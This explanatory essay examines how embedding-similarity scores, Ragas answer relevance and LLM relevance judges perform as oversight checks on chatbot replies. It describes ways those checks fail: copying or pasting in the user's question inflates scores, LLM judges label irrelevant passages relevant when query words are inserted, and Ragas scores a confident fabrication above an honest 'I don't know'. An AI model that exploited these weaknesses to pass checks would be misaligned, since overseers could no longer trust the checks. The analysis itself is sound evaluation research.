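Part of BERTScore's lead over COMET-22 came from systems that developers had tuned to score well on COMET-like metrics. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human ratings across whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BERTScore's slipped from 0.770 to 0.764. BERTScore had kept its agreement with human ratings because few developers of modern translation systems tune for it, so this result doesn't show that it would do so if they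 did. Some researchers have used BERTScore as a training reward for other tasks.

BERTScore also depends on a good reference. Human raters ranked the reference translation above every system in five language pairs, but around the middle in three others. BERTScore's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.148 lower in the second group, while GPT-4.1's was 0.030 lower. The two groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole drop. But the five scores whose agreement fell the most were the five that rely on overlap or embedding similarity with a reference.

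This problem may grow, because WMT (2026) planned to use references for its October 2026 conference that are either machine translations corrected by people or translations selected automatically. A reference that began as one system's output may favor systems with similar output. The planned baselines again included BERTScore, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The evaluation paper on the conference program, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If small models that anyone can download now judge translation well, the low cost of embeddings matters less than it did.

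### Flagging one bad output

Lavie and colleagues ran a test similar to an oversight check. They counted a translation as catastrophic if its human score was below 10 out of 100. Translations often scored this low because the system had written in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each scorer, they then looked for the threshold that best caught these translations.

They scored each check's flags with F1, the same formula BERTScore uses to combine precision and recall. Precision here is the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic, and recall is the share of catastrophic translations that the check flags. A check scores 50% if half its flags are wrong and it misses half the catastrophic translations.

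| English into | BERTScore | Second human rater | Control that never saw the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 84% | 98% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 51% | 78% | 18% |
| Serbian | 50% | 86% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 46% | 26% |
| Estonian | 16% | 24% | 14% |
| Russian | 10% | 13% | 13% |

BERTScore's 84% for Arabic is only about 8 points above the control, because so many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging all of them would have scored about 76%. In Bhojpuri and Serbian, BERTScore clearly beat the control but fell far short of a second human rater. In Russian, it did slightly worse than the control. The second rater also did badly there, so the raters hardly agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic, and no automatic score could have done well against those labels.

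These numbers are close to best-case because the organizers chose each threshold after seeing the human scores. A developer has to set the threshold in advance. The failures were also severe, such as text in the wrong script. A fluent reply that gives a baby's parent the wrong advice is likely to be harder to catch.

The same paper gives thresholds for comparing whole systems by their average BERTScores. A gap of 0.0029 has an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to come from the choice of test sentences. The gap has to be about 0.014, nearly five times as large, for an 80% chance that human raters would also see a significant difference. A developer can therefore measure a small improvement in BERTScore quite reliably without having good reason to think that people would notice it.

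WMT's 2026 edition also has a task in which participants make a yes-or-no decision on each segment. They submit a threshold along with their scores, and any segment that passes it counts as free of errors. Results on that task will be more informative about oversight than a correlation is.

### When many answers are right

Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other because they all have to say what the source text says, but good replies in a conversation can differ much more. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one person suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, even though they have no words in common and opposite meanings.

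Liu and colleagues tested whether scores borrowed from translation work for dialogue. They took 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, and gave each one five possible replies: one drawn at random from other conversations, three chosen or written by different models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the conversation. The researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the others.

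The table shows the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between each score and the human ratings of single replies.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | 0.226 | −0.139 |
| Greedy matching of word embeddings | 0.212 | 0.053 |
| BLEU, counting up to two-word sequences | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.948 | 0.955 |

The raters agreed closely with each other, so people could judge the replies consistently. The scores correlated only very weakly with the ratings on Twitter, and no score correlated significantly with them on Ubuntu. Greedy matching works in nearly the same way as BERTScore, except that it gives each word the same embedding in every sentence.

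Some errors are easy to understand. In one Twitter conversation, a person says they have never felt sadder and offers to tell the long story. The reference reply is a friendly offer to listen, but a reply saying the writer was "just so happy for you" got high embedding scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because "happy" is close to "welcome" in the reference, and both replies use "i" a lot. They conclude that these scores mostly measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

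The same study shows how misleading system averages can be. On Ubuntu, the average-embedding score gave 0.650 to a trained model that picks replies from a database and 0.571 to the better of two keyword-search methods. The margin of error was only 0.003, so the gap was real. But on the same dataset, the score had no significant correlation with people's ratings of the replies. The small margin of error means that the score was measured precisely, which isn't evidence that it measures quality.

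The study is old and fairly small. With 100 replies per dataset, a measured correlation can easily be off by 0.2, so the Ubuntu results don't rule out a weak positive relationship. The embeddings predate BERT, and Liu and colleagues expected scores based on better sentence embeddings to be the most promising replacement. Better embeddings could match more paraphrases to the reference, but they couldn't make the Turing reply resemble a refusal to see a movie, because the two replies mean different things.

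*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) makes the same distinction in its review of earlier work. It describes word-overlap scores as effective for translation and question answering but of little or no use for casual dialogue, which it attributes to dialogue being open-ended.

Questions put to chatbots vary widely in how many good answers they have. The honey question has one right verdict, so a good reference can stand in for most good answers, even if the wording varies. A request for weekend plans has thousands of good answers, and a single reference represents only one of them. Writing more references helps a little. For the image captions, Zhang and colleagues compared each caption with every available reference and kept the highest score. But someone has to write those references, and it isn't obvious how many an open-ended request needs.

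### Similarity between answers from current models

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether embedding similarity agrees with people about how similar two chatbot answers are. The study used 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, some of them edited to vary the form while keeping the content. Eight people took part, and three of them rated each pair, first for overall similarity and later for similarity of meaning and of form.

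| Score | Correlation with human ratings of similar meaning |
|---|---|
| Matching sentence by sentence, same encoder | 0.606 |
| BLEU | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L, based on shared words in the same order | 0.525 |
| One embedding per answer | 0.417 |

The encoder was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is large and recent. Two other encoders gave similar results when Qiu and colleagues examined which features of a text embeddings pick up. Comparing the embeddings of whole answers agreed only moderately with human ratings, and less than counting shared words did. Matching sentence by sentence with the same encoder did better. This suggests that a single embedding loses detail when it summarizes a long answer, which supports BERTScore's general approach of matching small pieces. However, with only 90 pairs, the differences between these correlations are uncertain.

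The correlation for similarity of form, such as whether both answers use lists, was 0.140, too low to be significant. One pair of answers had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but people rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how similar answers from 18 models to 279 prompts were. Two answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.899 if they came from the same model and 0.824 if they came from different models. Two answers picked at random from all the prompts averaged 0.105. Most of the scale therefore separates answers to different prompts, and differences between answers to the same prompt, including differences in quality, are confined to the top of the scale.

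In all of these ratings, people judged whether two answers were alike, not whether they were good, and two answers can be alike because both are wrong. A developer who judges a response by its similarity to a reference needs the score to track similarity of meaning, and needs that similarity to track quality. The 0.417 concerns only the first requirement.

### From the reference to the prompt

Developers often cite BERTScore's validation to support uses that the validation didn't cover. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a study of air quality during the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, uses BERTScore to compare model-written text with reference text, and justifies this by calling the score "highly correlated with human judgment". The original evidence for that correlation came from translations and image captions. The correlation might also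 hold for policy advice, but only human ratings of policy advice could show that.

Even within translation, agreement with human ratings can depend on the subject of the text. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a field new to the metrics. The metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, while people agreed with each other at 0.96. The paper recommends always reporting human agreement next to metric agreement, since 0.8 is excellent for a metric if people agree at 0.8 but mediocre if they agree at 0.96.

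Replacing the reference with the user's prompt is a much bigger change, because it alters what a high score rewards. A model answering a question normally can't see the reference, so a match most likely means the answer is right. But the model can see the prompt, and copying it gets a perfect BERTScore, just as it gets a perfect cosine similarity.

Lowering precision for unmatched words makes sense when a response is compared with a trusted answer, because a word that resembles nothing in that answer may be an error or an irrelevant addition. When the response is compared with the prompt, the unmatched word may be the answer itself. "Botulism" has no close match in the parent's question about honey, so including it lowers precision, and a reply that warns against honey without giving the reason may score higher.

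Metrics can judge a translation without a reference. In WMT's 2025 tests, GEMBA-v2, which asks an LLM to rate a translation against its source text, scored 0.811 across whole systems, above BERTScore's 0.770. COMETKiwi, a model trained on human ratings that encodes the source text and translation together, scored only 0.526. Translation is the easier case, because the source text contains everything the translation should say, while the parent's question contains no medical advice.

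## What search research found about judging relevance

Search engineers have been scoring texts against questions since the 1950s. To test their systems, they had to work out what makes a text relevant and how much people agree about it. A developer who scores chatbot replies against prompts faces the same two problems.

Early tests treated a document as relevant if it was about the subject of the question. In 1971 the information scientist William Cooper proposed separating this topical relevance from utility, meaning whether the document is useful to the person who asked. He pointed out that utility may depend on how recent a document is or how credible its source is. For the parent who asked about honey, a history of its use as a cough remedy and a leaflet the parent has already read are both on topic, but neither helps much in deciding what to give the baby.

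Cosine similarity between a question and a text is much closer to topical relevance than to utility. The encoder receives only the two texts, so it has no information about what the parent already knows, and nothing in the calculation checks whether a claim is true. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) distinguishes the "aboutness" that library catalogs describe from the relevance that search systems aim for. In those terms, an embedding score mostly measures aboutness. Training an encoder on questions and their answers moves the score somewhat closer to relevance.

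### Test collections and pools

Researchers compare search systems on a test collection, which is a fixed set of documents and questions (called topics) with human judgments of which documents are relevant to each question. The design comes from experiments at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England in the 1950s and 1960s. The main venue for it since 1992 has been TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, run by the US standards agency NIST.

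Nobody can read millions of documents for every question, so TREC uses pooling. Many systems run a search for the same question, the organizers merge each system's top results (usually the top 100) into one pool, and an assessor reads the documents in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Older collections recorded a yes or no for each document, while newer ones often use grades, such as the four in TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track: perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related and non-relevant.

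When relevance is graded, the usual measure is nDCG@10. It adds up the grades of a system's first ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the highest sum any ordering could produce. If only one text is relevant and the system ranks it second, the score is 1/log₂(3), or about 0.63.

In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees of NIST lists the simplifying assumptions behind test collections, including that topical similarity can stand in for relevance and that all relevant documents are equally desirable. She also lists the standard objection, "topical similarity is not utility", and replies that a test collection only has to show which of two systems is better. She says the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they change with the assessor, and that scores from two different collections can't be compared.

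A fixed threshold on prompt-response similarity relies on comparing absolute scores across very different questions, which Voorhees avoids.

### How much people disagree

The first attempt at a search test ended because the two groups involved disagreed about which documents were relevant. In that study, which Gull published in 1956, the groups used rival indexing methods to search the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests, and each group then judged the results. Saracevic reports that even after they had reconsidered each other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9% of the relevant documents. Most later tests avoided the problem by using one judge per question.

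The same person's relevance judgments also change over time. In 1964 Resnick and Savage asked 46 technical professionals which reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then asked again a month later. According to Saracevic's review, their two sets of judgments agreed 54% of the time for full documents and 70% for bare citations.

Percentage agreement can overstate how well judges agree, so researchers often use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance* gives an example in which two judges agree on 370 of 400 documents, or 92.5%. Both accept most of the documents, so chance alone would produce about 66.5% agreement. Kappa is then (0.925 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665) = 0.776. By the textbook's rule of thumb, a kappa below 0.67 is a doubtful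 basis for an evaluation.

If judges differ this much, the ranking of search systems might depend on who did the judging. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this with two TREC collections. For TREC-4, the assessor who had written each question and two others independently judged documents for it. There were 14 assessors in total, according to the NIST slide *Experiment 1*. The additional assessors each judged up to 200 documents that the original assessor had accepted and 200 that they had rejected. For TREC-6, people at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 questions.

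Saracevic reports the overlap between judges, which is the number of documents they all accepted as relevant divided by the number that at least one accepted. It was 30% in TREC-4 and 33% in TREC-6. If two judges each accept 100 documents, a 33% overlap means that they agree on 50 of the 150 documents accepted in total, so each rejects half of what the other accepts.

Voorhees then ranked the competing systems, 33 in TREC-4 and 74 in TREC-6, using different combinations of the judgments. The rankings hardly changed. NIST's *Consistency* reports an average Kendall correlation of 0.938 between them, which means about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

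NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons why rankings of search systems stay similar when different assessors judge relevance. First, each system's score is an average over many questions, so one assessor's unusual judgments on one question have little effect. The rankings were already highly correlated with only 25 questions. Second, most questions have a core of documents that every assessor accepts as relevant, and search systems tend to rank those documents above the marginal ones.

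This stability has limits. In Saracevic's summary of seven such studies, the order of systems varied considerably from question to question and changed when only highly relevant documents counted. In a 2001 study by Voorhees, some systems were better at finding highly relevant pages and others at finding generally relevant ones. Three assessors in that study agreed on the best page for a question only 34% of the time. Kekäläinen, whose 2005 study the Stanford NLP Group cites as a contrast to Voorhees, argues that the choice of measure substantially affects the rankings when judgments are graded.

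Much of the material that TREC accepted as relevant was only loosely relevant. In 2002, Sormunen had nine master's students re-grade 5,271 TREC documents on a four-point scale. Of the documents TREC had accepted as relevant, the students rated 25% not relevant at all and another 36% marginally relevant. A similarity score that reproduced the TREC labels perfectly would therefore have passed many documents that these readers found marginally relevant or irrelevant.

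### The same test on modern search

Older TREC topics came with a paragraph describing what the searcher wanted. Newer collections often give only the typed query, which makes them more like chatbot traffic. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning collection, which has 43 queries from Bing's logs and short passages instead of full articles. Eight academics who work on search re-judged the passages, with two assigned to each query.

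| Comparison | Share of judgments in common, yes/no | Share in common, four grades |
|---|---|---|
| New judges with the original assessor | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| New judges with each other | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.42 to 0.63 |

Agreement with the original assessor was low even for yes/no judgments, with a kappa of about 0.3. This was partly because Parry and colleagues left out most of the passages that the original assessor had rejected, on which they expected people to agree more. Even so, the resulting ranking of systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.897 with the official one, so about 95% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both.

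The disagreements were often reasonable. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", two judges both wanted a distance or travel time for a top grade, but one gave partial credit to any passage placing the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most of the passages. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, one judge imagined the sibling of a patient and the other a reader with medical training who already knew the terms. Both judged utility, but for different people, and they agreed barely more often than chance.

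Parry and colleagues also ranked the passages by their judges' average grades and scored that ranking against the official labels, as they would for a search system. The ranking got an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best automatic systems, which use language models to re-rank results, were already reaching 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might be fitting the original assessor's tastes more than finding better passages.

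### From rankings to single replies

An oversight check judges one text at a time, which is where this research found people least consistent. Schmidt and colleagues advise reporting how well people agree with each other alongside how well a translation metric agrees with them. So that advice applies here too, and following it requires labels from at least two people.

Some replies cause less disagreement. Almost everyone who knows the medical advice would reject a reply that recommends honey for a baby, and the volunteers who rated dialogue replies for Liu and colleagues agreed closely. Disagreement is likely to be worse when a question doesn't make the user's purpose clear, as with the dysarthria query. Writing down what counts as a good answer should reduce disagreement, though the Paris judges still differed after describing nearly the same need.

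Voorhees's result also supports the use of embedding scores less than it may appear to, because assessors' errors partly cancel out in an average, but an encoder that favors text repeating the question's words makes the same error every time.

### Where embedding search ranks the wrong text higher

Fayyaz and colleagues measured several such errors in dense retrievers, search systems that rank documents by comparing embeddings. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, began with Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts such as who published a video game. They turned each fact into a question and found the one sentence in the article that names both the subject and the answer. They could then build pairs of texts that differed in one respect, with 250 questions per test:

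- To test for the answer itself, they replaced the answer sentence with another sentence about the same subject that lacked the answer.
- To test position, they moved the answer sentence from the start of the text to a later point.
- To test length, they compared the answer sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
- To test literal matching, they changed a name to a variant, such as "US" to "United States", so that it no longer matched the question exactly.
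- To test repetition, they added two sentences that mentioned the subject again, or two that did not.

Retrievers gave higher scores to texts that were short, put the answer early, repeated the subject's name or spelled it exactly as the question did. None of these features makes an answer more correct. For exact spelling, the t-statistic was 14.37 for the retriever Contriever-MSMARCO and 16.62 for Dragon+. A t-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, and with 250 pairs anything above 1.97 is unlikely to be chance. Dividing the two t-statistics by √250 gives an average advantage for exact matches of about one standard deviation of the differences, which is large.

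Including the answer in a text had mixed effects on its score. Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, trained on real search questions with labeled passages, scored texts with the answer higher on average. Contriever, trained on unlabeled text, tended to score them lower. Training can evidently lead an encoder to score texts higher when they contain the answer, but in most retrievers the answer affected scores less than length, position and exact wording did.

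Fayyaz and colleagues then compared a text that had these features with one that had the answer. The first text, the foil, gave the subject's name twice, then a sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. For the question of who publishes *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The second text contained the sentence naming Ubisoft as publisher, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. The table compares the results with ordinary search on 2.7 million passages.

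| Retriever | Relevant passages found in top ten, ordinary search | Pairs where the text with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 75% | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 74% | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 71% | 2.4% |
| Contriever-MSMARCO | 71% | 0.8% |
| RetroMAE | 68% | 0.4% |
| Contriever | 41% | 0.4% |

Two other models did little better. ColBERT, which matches token by token much as BERTScore does, chose the text with the answer in 7.6% of pairs, and the larger ReasonIR-8B chose it in 8.0%.

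An encoder can do well at search and still fail this test because the wrong passages are different. In a search over 2.7 million passages, nearly all are about something else, so recognizing the subject is enough to rule out most of them. In the constructed pairs, the foil is entirely about the subject, so recognizing the subject doesn't rule it out.

The test is deliberately extreme. Few real documents or correct chatbot replies contain one useful sentence among eight from an unrelated article, and a score that falls when most of a text is off topic is partly working as intended. The foil is the more realistic half of the test, since a reply can easily repeat the user's key terms and then add something true but irrelevant. The single-feature tests apply better to oversight. They suggest that a similarity check would tend to penalize thorough replies and replies that use a different name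 for the same thing.

### Negation and the limits of one embedding

Search systems also have trouble with "not". *NevIR* (Weller et al., 2023) tested them on pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation. Each pair comes with two queries, one matching each document. A system has to rank the right document higher for both queries, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Most systems did no better than guessing, and some did worse. An encoder that gives both documents nearly the same embedding will tend to rank them in the same order for both queries, getting one right and one wrong.

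van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed the result and added newer systems and a second dataset, ExcluIR, whose queries ask for one thing while excluding another. Only two kinds of system performed reasonably on both. One was the cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and the document together and outputs a score. The other was a language model that re-orders a whole list of results. Neither relies on comparing two separately computed embeddings, so neither has the low cost that makes embedding checks attractive.

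Weller and colleagues note that ignoring negation may do little harm when a search system only collects candidates for a later, more careful step. An oversight check, however, is often the last step before the user. They also found that training on examples with negation improved results significantly, so part of the weakness comes from the encoders' training data.

Another limit comes from geometry, and better training can't remove it. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, so that every text is a direction on a circle, and four documents A, B, C and D lie around it in that order. A query returns the two documents closest to it. Those two are always neighbors on the circle, so no query can return A and C together, or B and D. Wherever the four documents sit, two of the six possible pairs are unavailable. More dimensions allow more combinations, but for any fixed number of dimensions, a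 large enough collection will have combinations that no query can return.

Weller and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, make this argument in general form and test it with LIMIT, a dataset of simple texts whose queries call for many different combinations of documents. They tried models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions and cut the embeddings to as few as 32. Scores rose with the number of dimensions, even on a version with just 46 documents. Training on similar examples barely helped, which suggests that unfamiliar material was not the cause of the low scores.

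This finding applies only indirectly to a check that compares one prompt with one reply, because such a check never has to return a combination of items. It matters more for checks that search a large store, such as one that looks for the past incidents most similar to a new output. If the relevant incidents share an unusual property, there may be no direction in the embedding space that retrieves them together.

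### The dispute over language models as relevance judges

Since 2023, search researchers have argued about whether a language model can replace the human assessor. Thomas and Craswell (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, argued that it can, based on work at Microsoft. They collected careful feedback from real searchers, chose a model and a prompt that agreed with it, and used them to label documents in bulk. The labels were as accurate as those of hired human labelers and as useful for identifying the best systems and the hardest queries. Using searchers' feedback brings the labels closer to what searchers find useful than a third party's opinion of the topic would. But simple rewordings of the prompt changed the model's accuracy unpredictably, so Thomas and Craswell still want high-quality human labels to check it against.

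UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the Bing relevance assessor, let researchers outside Microsoft try the method. Upadhyay and colleagues used it at TREC in 2024 and concluded that its labels could replace human ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

Ian Soboroff of NIST argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that labels from a model limit what an evaluation can detect. If the model wrongly rejects a good passage, a better system that finds the passage loses points. Human labels contain errors too, but they come from the kind of reader the search system is meant to serve.

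Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, raise the related problem of circularity. If developers build a search system on the same model that grades it, a high grade may show only that the model's grades are consistent with its own search results. They consider two replies, that the judge may need too much compute to use for searching and that it may have information the search system lacks. The first reply fails once developers use such a model to re-rank a handful of top results, which is now common. Clarke and Dietz made the circularity objection to the TREC 2024 conclusion in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024).

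Both sides can accept much of the evidence, because a judge may rank whole systems well and still be unreliable on single documents, as human assessors are. For oversight, it matters more whether the judge errs mostly in one direction. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found such a bias in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. Thomas had argued for LLM judges the year before. The team had several commercial and open models label short passages, and some of the models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the models called passages relevant more often than people did, especially passages that contained words from the query.

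To test the cause, Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and many of the models then labeled those passages relevant. Overall agreement had hidden this weakness because most passages in an ordinary test can't show whether a model is responding to shared words or to real relevance. The paper concludes that a model's "not relevant" label is more trustworthy than its "relevant" label. This is inconvenient for someone deciding whether a reply can go out to a user, because the mistake that matters most is approving a bad reply.

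Language models and encoders can therefore both make the error of rewarding text that repeats the question's words. The error is easier to correct in a language model, because a developer can ask it whether the text answers the question or have it quote the sentence that does. An encoder comparison gives only a cosine score, so a developer can't check it this way.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) has models label Wikipedia articles from two older test collections and give a rationale with each verdict, to check whether they are right for the right reason. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines overrating directly. The models in *LLMs as Assessors*, which include Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are small and well behind those available at the end of 2026, and the models that Alaofi and colleagues fooled are older still. Newer judges may be harder to mislead with query words. A developer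 can easily repeat the test by pasting the user's question into an unrelated reply and seeing whether the verdict changes.

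## Scores that rebuild the question from the answer, and evasive answers

A language model can help check a reply without judging it, by reading the reply alone and writing the question it seems to answer. A second step compares that question with the one the user asked. If the user asked about mitochondria and the reply is about the Eiffel Tower, the model will write a question about the Eiffel Tower, which is very different from the user's question.

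Prompt-response similarity compares a question with an answer, even though the two should differ. This method avoids that weakness by comparing two questions, so an encoder trained on paraphrases is suitable. A reply can also use words that the user didn't, such as "botulism", without lowering its score, as long as the model can still reconstruct the question.

### Ragas answer relevance

Ragas, a free toolkit for testing systems that look up documents and then answer from them, popularized the method under the name answer relevance. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, prompt a language model to write n questions from the answer and then average their cosine similarities with the real question:

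answer relevance = (1/n) × (cos(q, q₁) + cos(q, q₂) + … + cos(q, qₙ))

Here q is the embedding of the user's question, and q₁ to qₙ are the embeddings of the guesses. Ragas' documentation page, *Response Relevancy*, gives 3 as the default for n. In its example, a user asks where France is and what its capital is. If the reply gives only the location, all three guesses are only about the location, which lowers the average.

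By design, the score does not measure whether a reply is true. In another example from the documentation, a reply that dates the first Super Bowl to January 15, 1967 scores 0.917. A model would generate much the same question from a reply with the wrong year, so that reply would score about as high.

To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022 and had ChatGPT write a question about each. ChatGPT then answered each question twice, once normally and once when told to answer incompletely. Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed about 90% of the time. Answer relevance was higher for the annotators' choice in 78% of pairs. ChatGPT's own judgments matched the annotators' choice in 52% of pairs when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when it compared the two directly, which is worse than guessing.

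With only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. The two baselines also relied on a 2023 model that is much weaker than current ones. The larger limitation is that every pair contrasted a complete answer with an incomplete one, so the test included no false answers, refusals or echoes. The 78% is therefore evidence only that the score detects missing parts, as in the France example.

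### The zero for noncommittal answers

Ragas' software adds a rule for replies such as "I don't know", although neither the 2023 formula nor the documentation page mentions it. Langfuse's vendor guide, *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, explains that Ragas gives evasive or noncommittal answers a score of 0. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the same logic, specifies that the model flags noncommittal answers as it writes its guesses, and that the score becomes 0 only if every guess is flagged. If two of three guesses are flagged, the reply keeps its full average.

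This rule can affect the score more than the cosines do. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal research tools, recalculated answer relevance without the rule for two prompts on a set of contract questions. Both prompts then scored around 0.9, with little difference between them. A system whose committed answers all score 0.9 would average 0.72 with the rule if a fifth of its answers were noncommittal, and 0.54 if two-fifths were. The study concludes that the metric mainly reflects the rate of noncommittal answers. A developer could get most of the same information by counting those answers.

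Whether "I don't know" deserves a zero depends on what the score is for. For a question that the system's documents can't answer, the table compares how Ragas and three other methods score an honest "I don't know" and a confident false answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) criticizes plain accuracy for treating the two alike. *CRAG* (2024) and *MTRAG* (2025) are benchmarks for systems that answer from documents.

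| Scoring method | Honest "I don't know" | False answer, on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas answer relevance | 0 | its average cosine, such as 0.9 |
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| CRAG | 0 | −1 |
| MTRAG | 1 | 0 |

Ragas is the only one of the four that ranks the fabrication above the honest admission. Langfuse defends the zero, arguing that a refusal doesn't address the question, even when refusing was right. If refusals counted as relevant, a model could become more cautious without its score dropping. Langfuse therefore recommends recording refusals as a separate score, which works well as long as someone looks at both scores. A developer who chooses between models by relevance alone will tend to pick the one that fabricates.

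MTRAG's method corrects the ordering, but it requires labels showing which questions the documents can answer. It gives "I don't know" a 0 for an answerable question and a 1 for an unanswerable one. The benchmark's own detector recognizes such replies with more than 97% accuracy, but the labels are harder to get because nobody has labeled the questions in live traffic.

### Tests on telecom documents, textbooks and *Alice*

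Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, tested Ragas at Ericsson on 715 questions about telecom standards. Each system retrieved one passage per question and answered from it. The researchers compared scores for questions where the system retrieved the right passage with scores where it retrieved the wrong one. "Adapted" encoders were trained further on telecom text.

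| Encoder | Answer relevance, right passage | Answer relevance, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BGE-large | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| BGE-large, adapted | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Changing the encoder moved the answer relevance score much more than retrieving the wrong passage did. With BGE-large, answer relevance differed by 0.04 between right and wrong passages, while Ragas's factual correctness score, which uses a reference answer, fell from 0.77 with the right passages to 0.24 with the wrong ones. With a fine-tuned Mistral as the language model and the adapted BGE-large as the encoder, answer relevance was 0.36 for both.

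The gap is small partly because answer relevance isn't meant to judge whether a reply is true, and a reply based on the wrong passage can still address the question. The effect of the encoder is harder to justify. Adapting BGE-large made it a better encoder for this material, raising the share of questions for which it found the right passage from 69.1% to 72.7%, yet the average relevance of replies based on the right passage fell from 0.78 to 0.55. Promptfoo's *Answer Relevance* describes the same kind of check with an example threshold of 0.7, which the average score would meet with the original encoder but not with the adapted one.

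Roychowdhury and colleagues also read the guessed questions and found that some were incorrect or only trivially reworded the answer. But they mainly object to treating a cosine as an absolute measurement. They call answer relevance relatively unreliable for interpretation and report detailed results only for other scores. The OECD lists the formula in its catalogue but neither vets nor endorses the entries.

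A newer study reports strong agreement between automatic scores and human ratings, but almost every answer in it was good. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Ragas scores for the programming language R and tested them on an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A system answered 30 questions about each text. Two annotators rated every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance, and the researchers rounded the automatic scores to the same scale, with cutoffs at 0.25 and 0.75.

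| Text | Same rating as annotators | AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90.0% | 0.946 | 0 |
| Policy brief | 80.0% | 0.862 | 0 |
| *Alice* | 81.7% | 0.854 | −0.066 |

AC2 and weighted kappa both correct for chance agreement and give half credit for ratings one step apart, but they estimate chance differently. On the first two texts, both annotators rated every answer fully relevant, which alone makes weighted kappa 0. On the anatomy questions, 27 answers had an automatic score of 1 and three had 0.5, so weighted agreement was 28.5/30, or 0.95. Agreement would have been the same whichever three answers had scored 0.5, so chance agreement is also 0.95 and weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.

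AC2 stays high when nearly all ratings are the same because it assumes much less agreement by chance. That makes it a reasonable summary of how often two raters agree. But a check that passed every answer would have matched the annotators on all 60 answers from the first two texts, while the automatic score matched them on 51.

The *Alice* questions are more informative because the annotators marked at least one answer down. The published agreement and error figures are consistent with the automatic score putting one answer in the top category when both annotators rated it not relevant, and giving a 0 to another that both considered fully relevant. One or two bad answers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are the study's only evidence about catching bad answers, and the score seems to have missed the clearest one.

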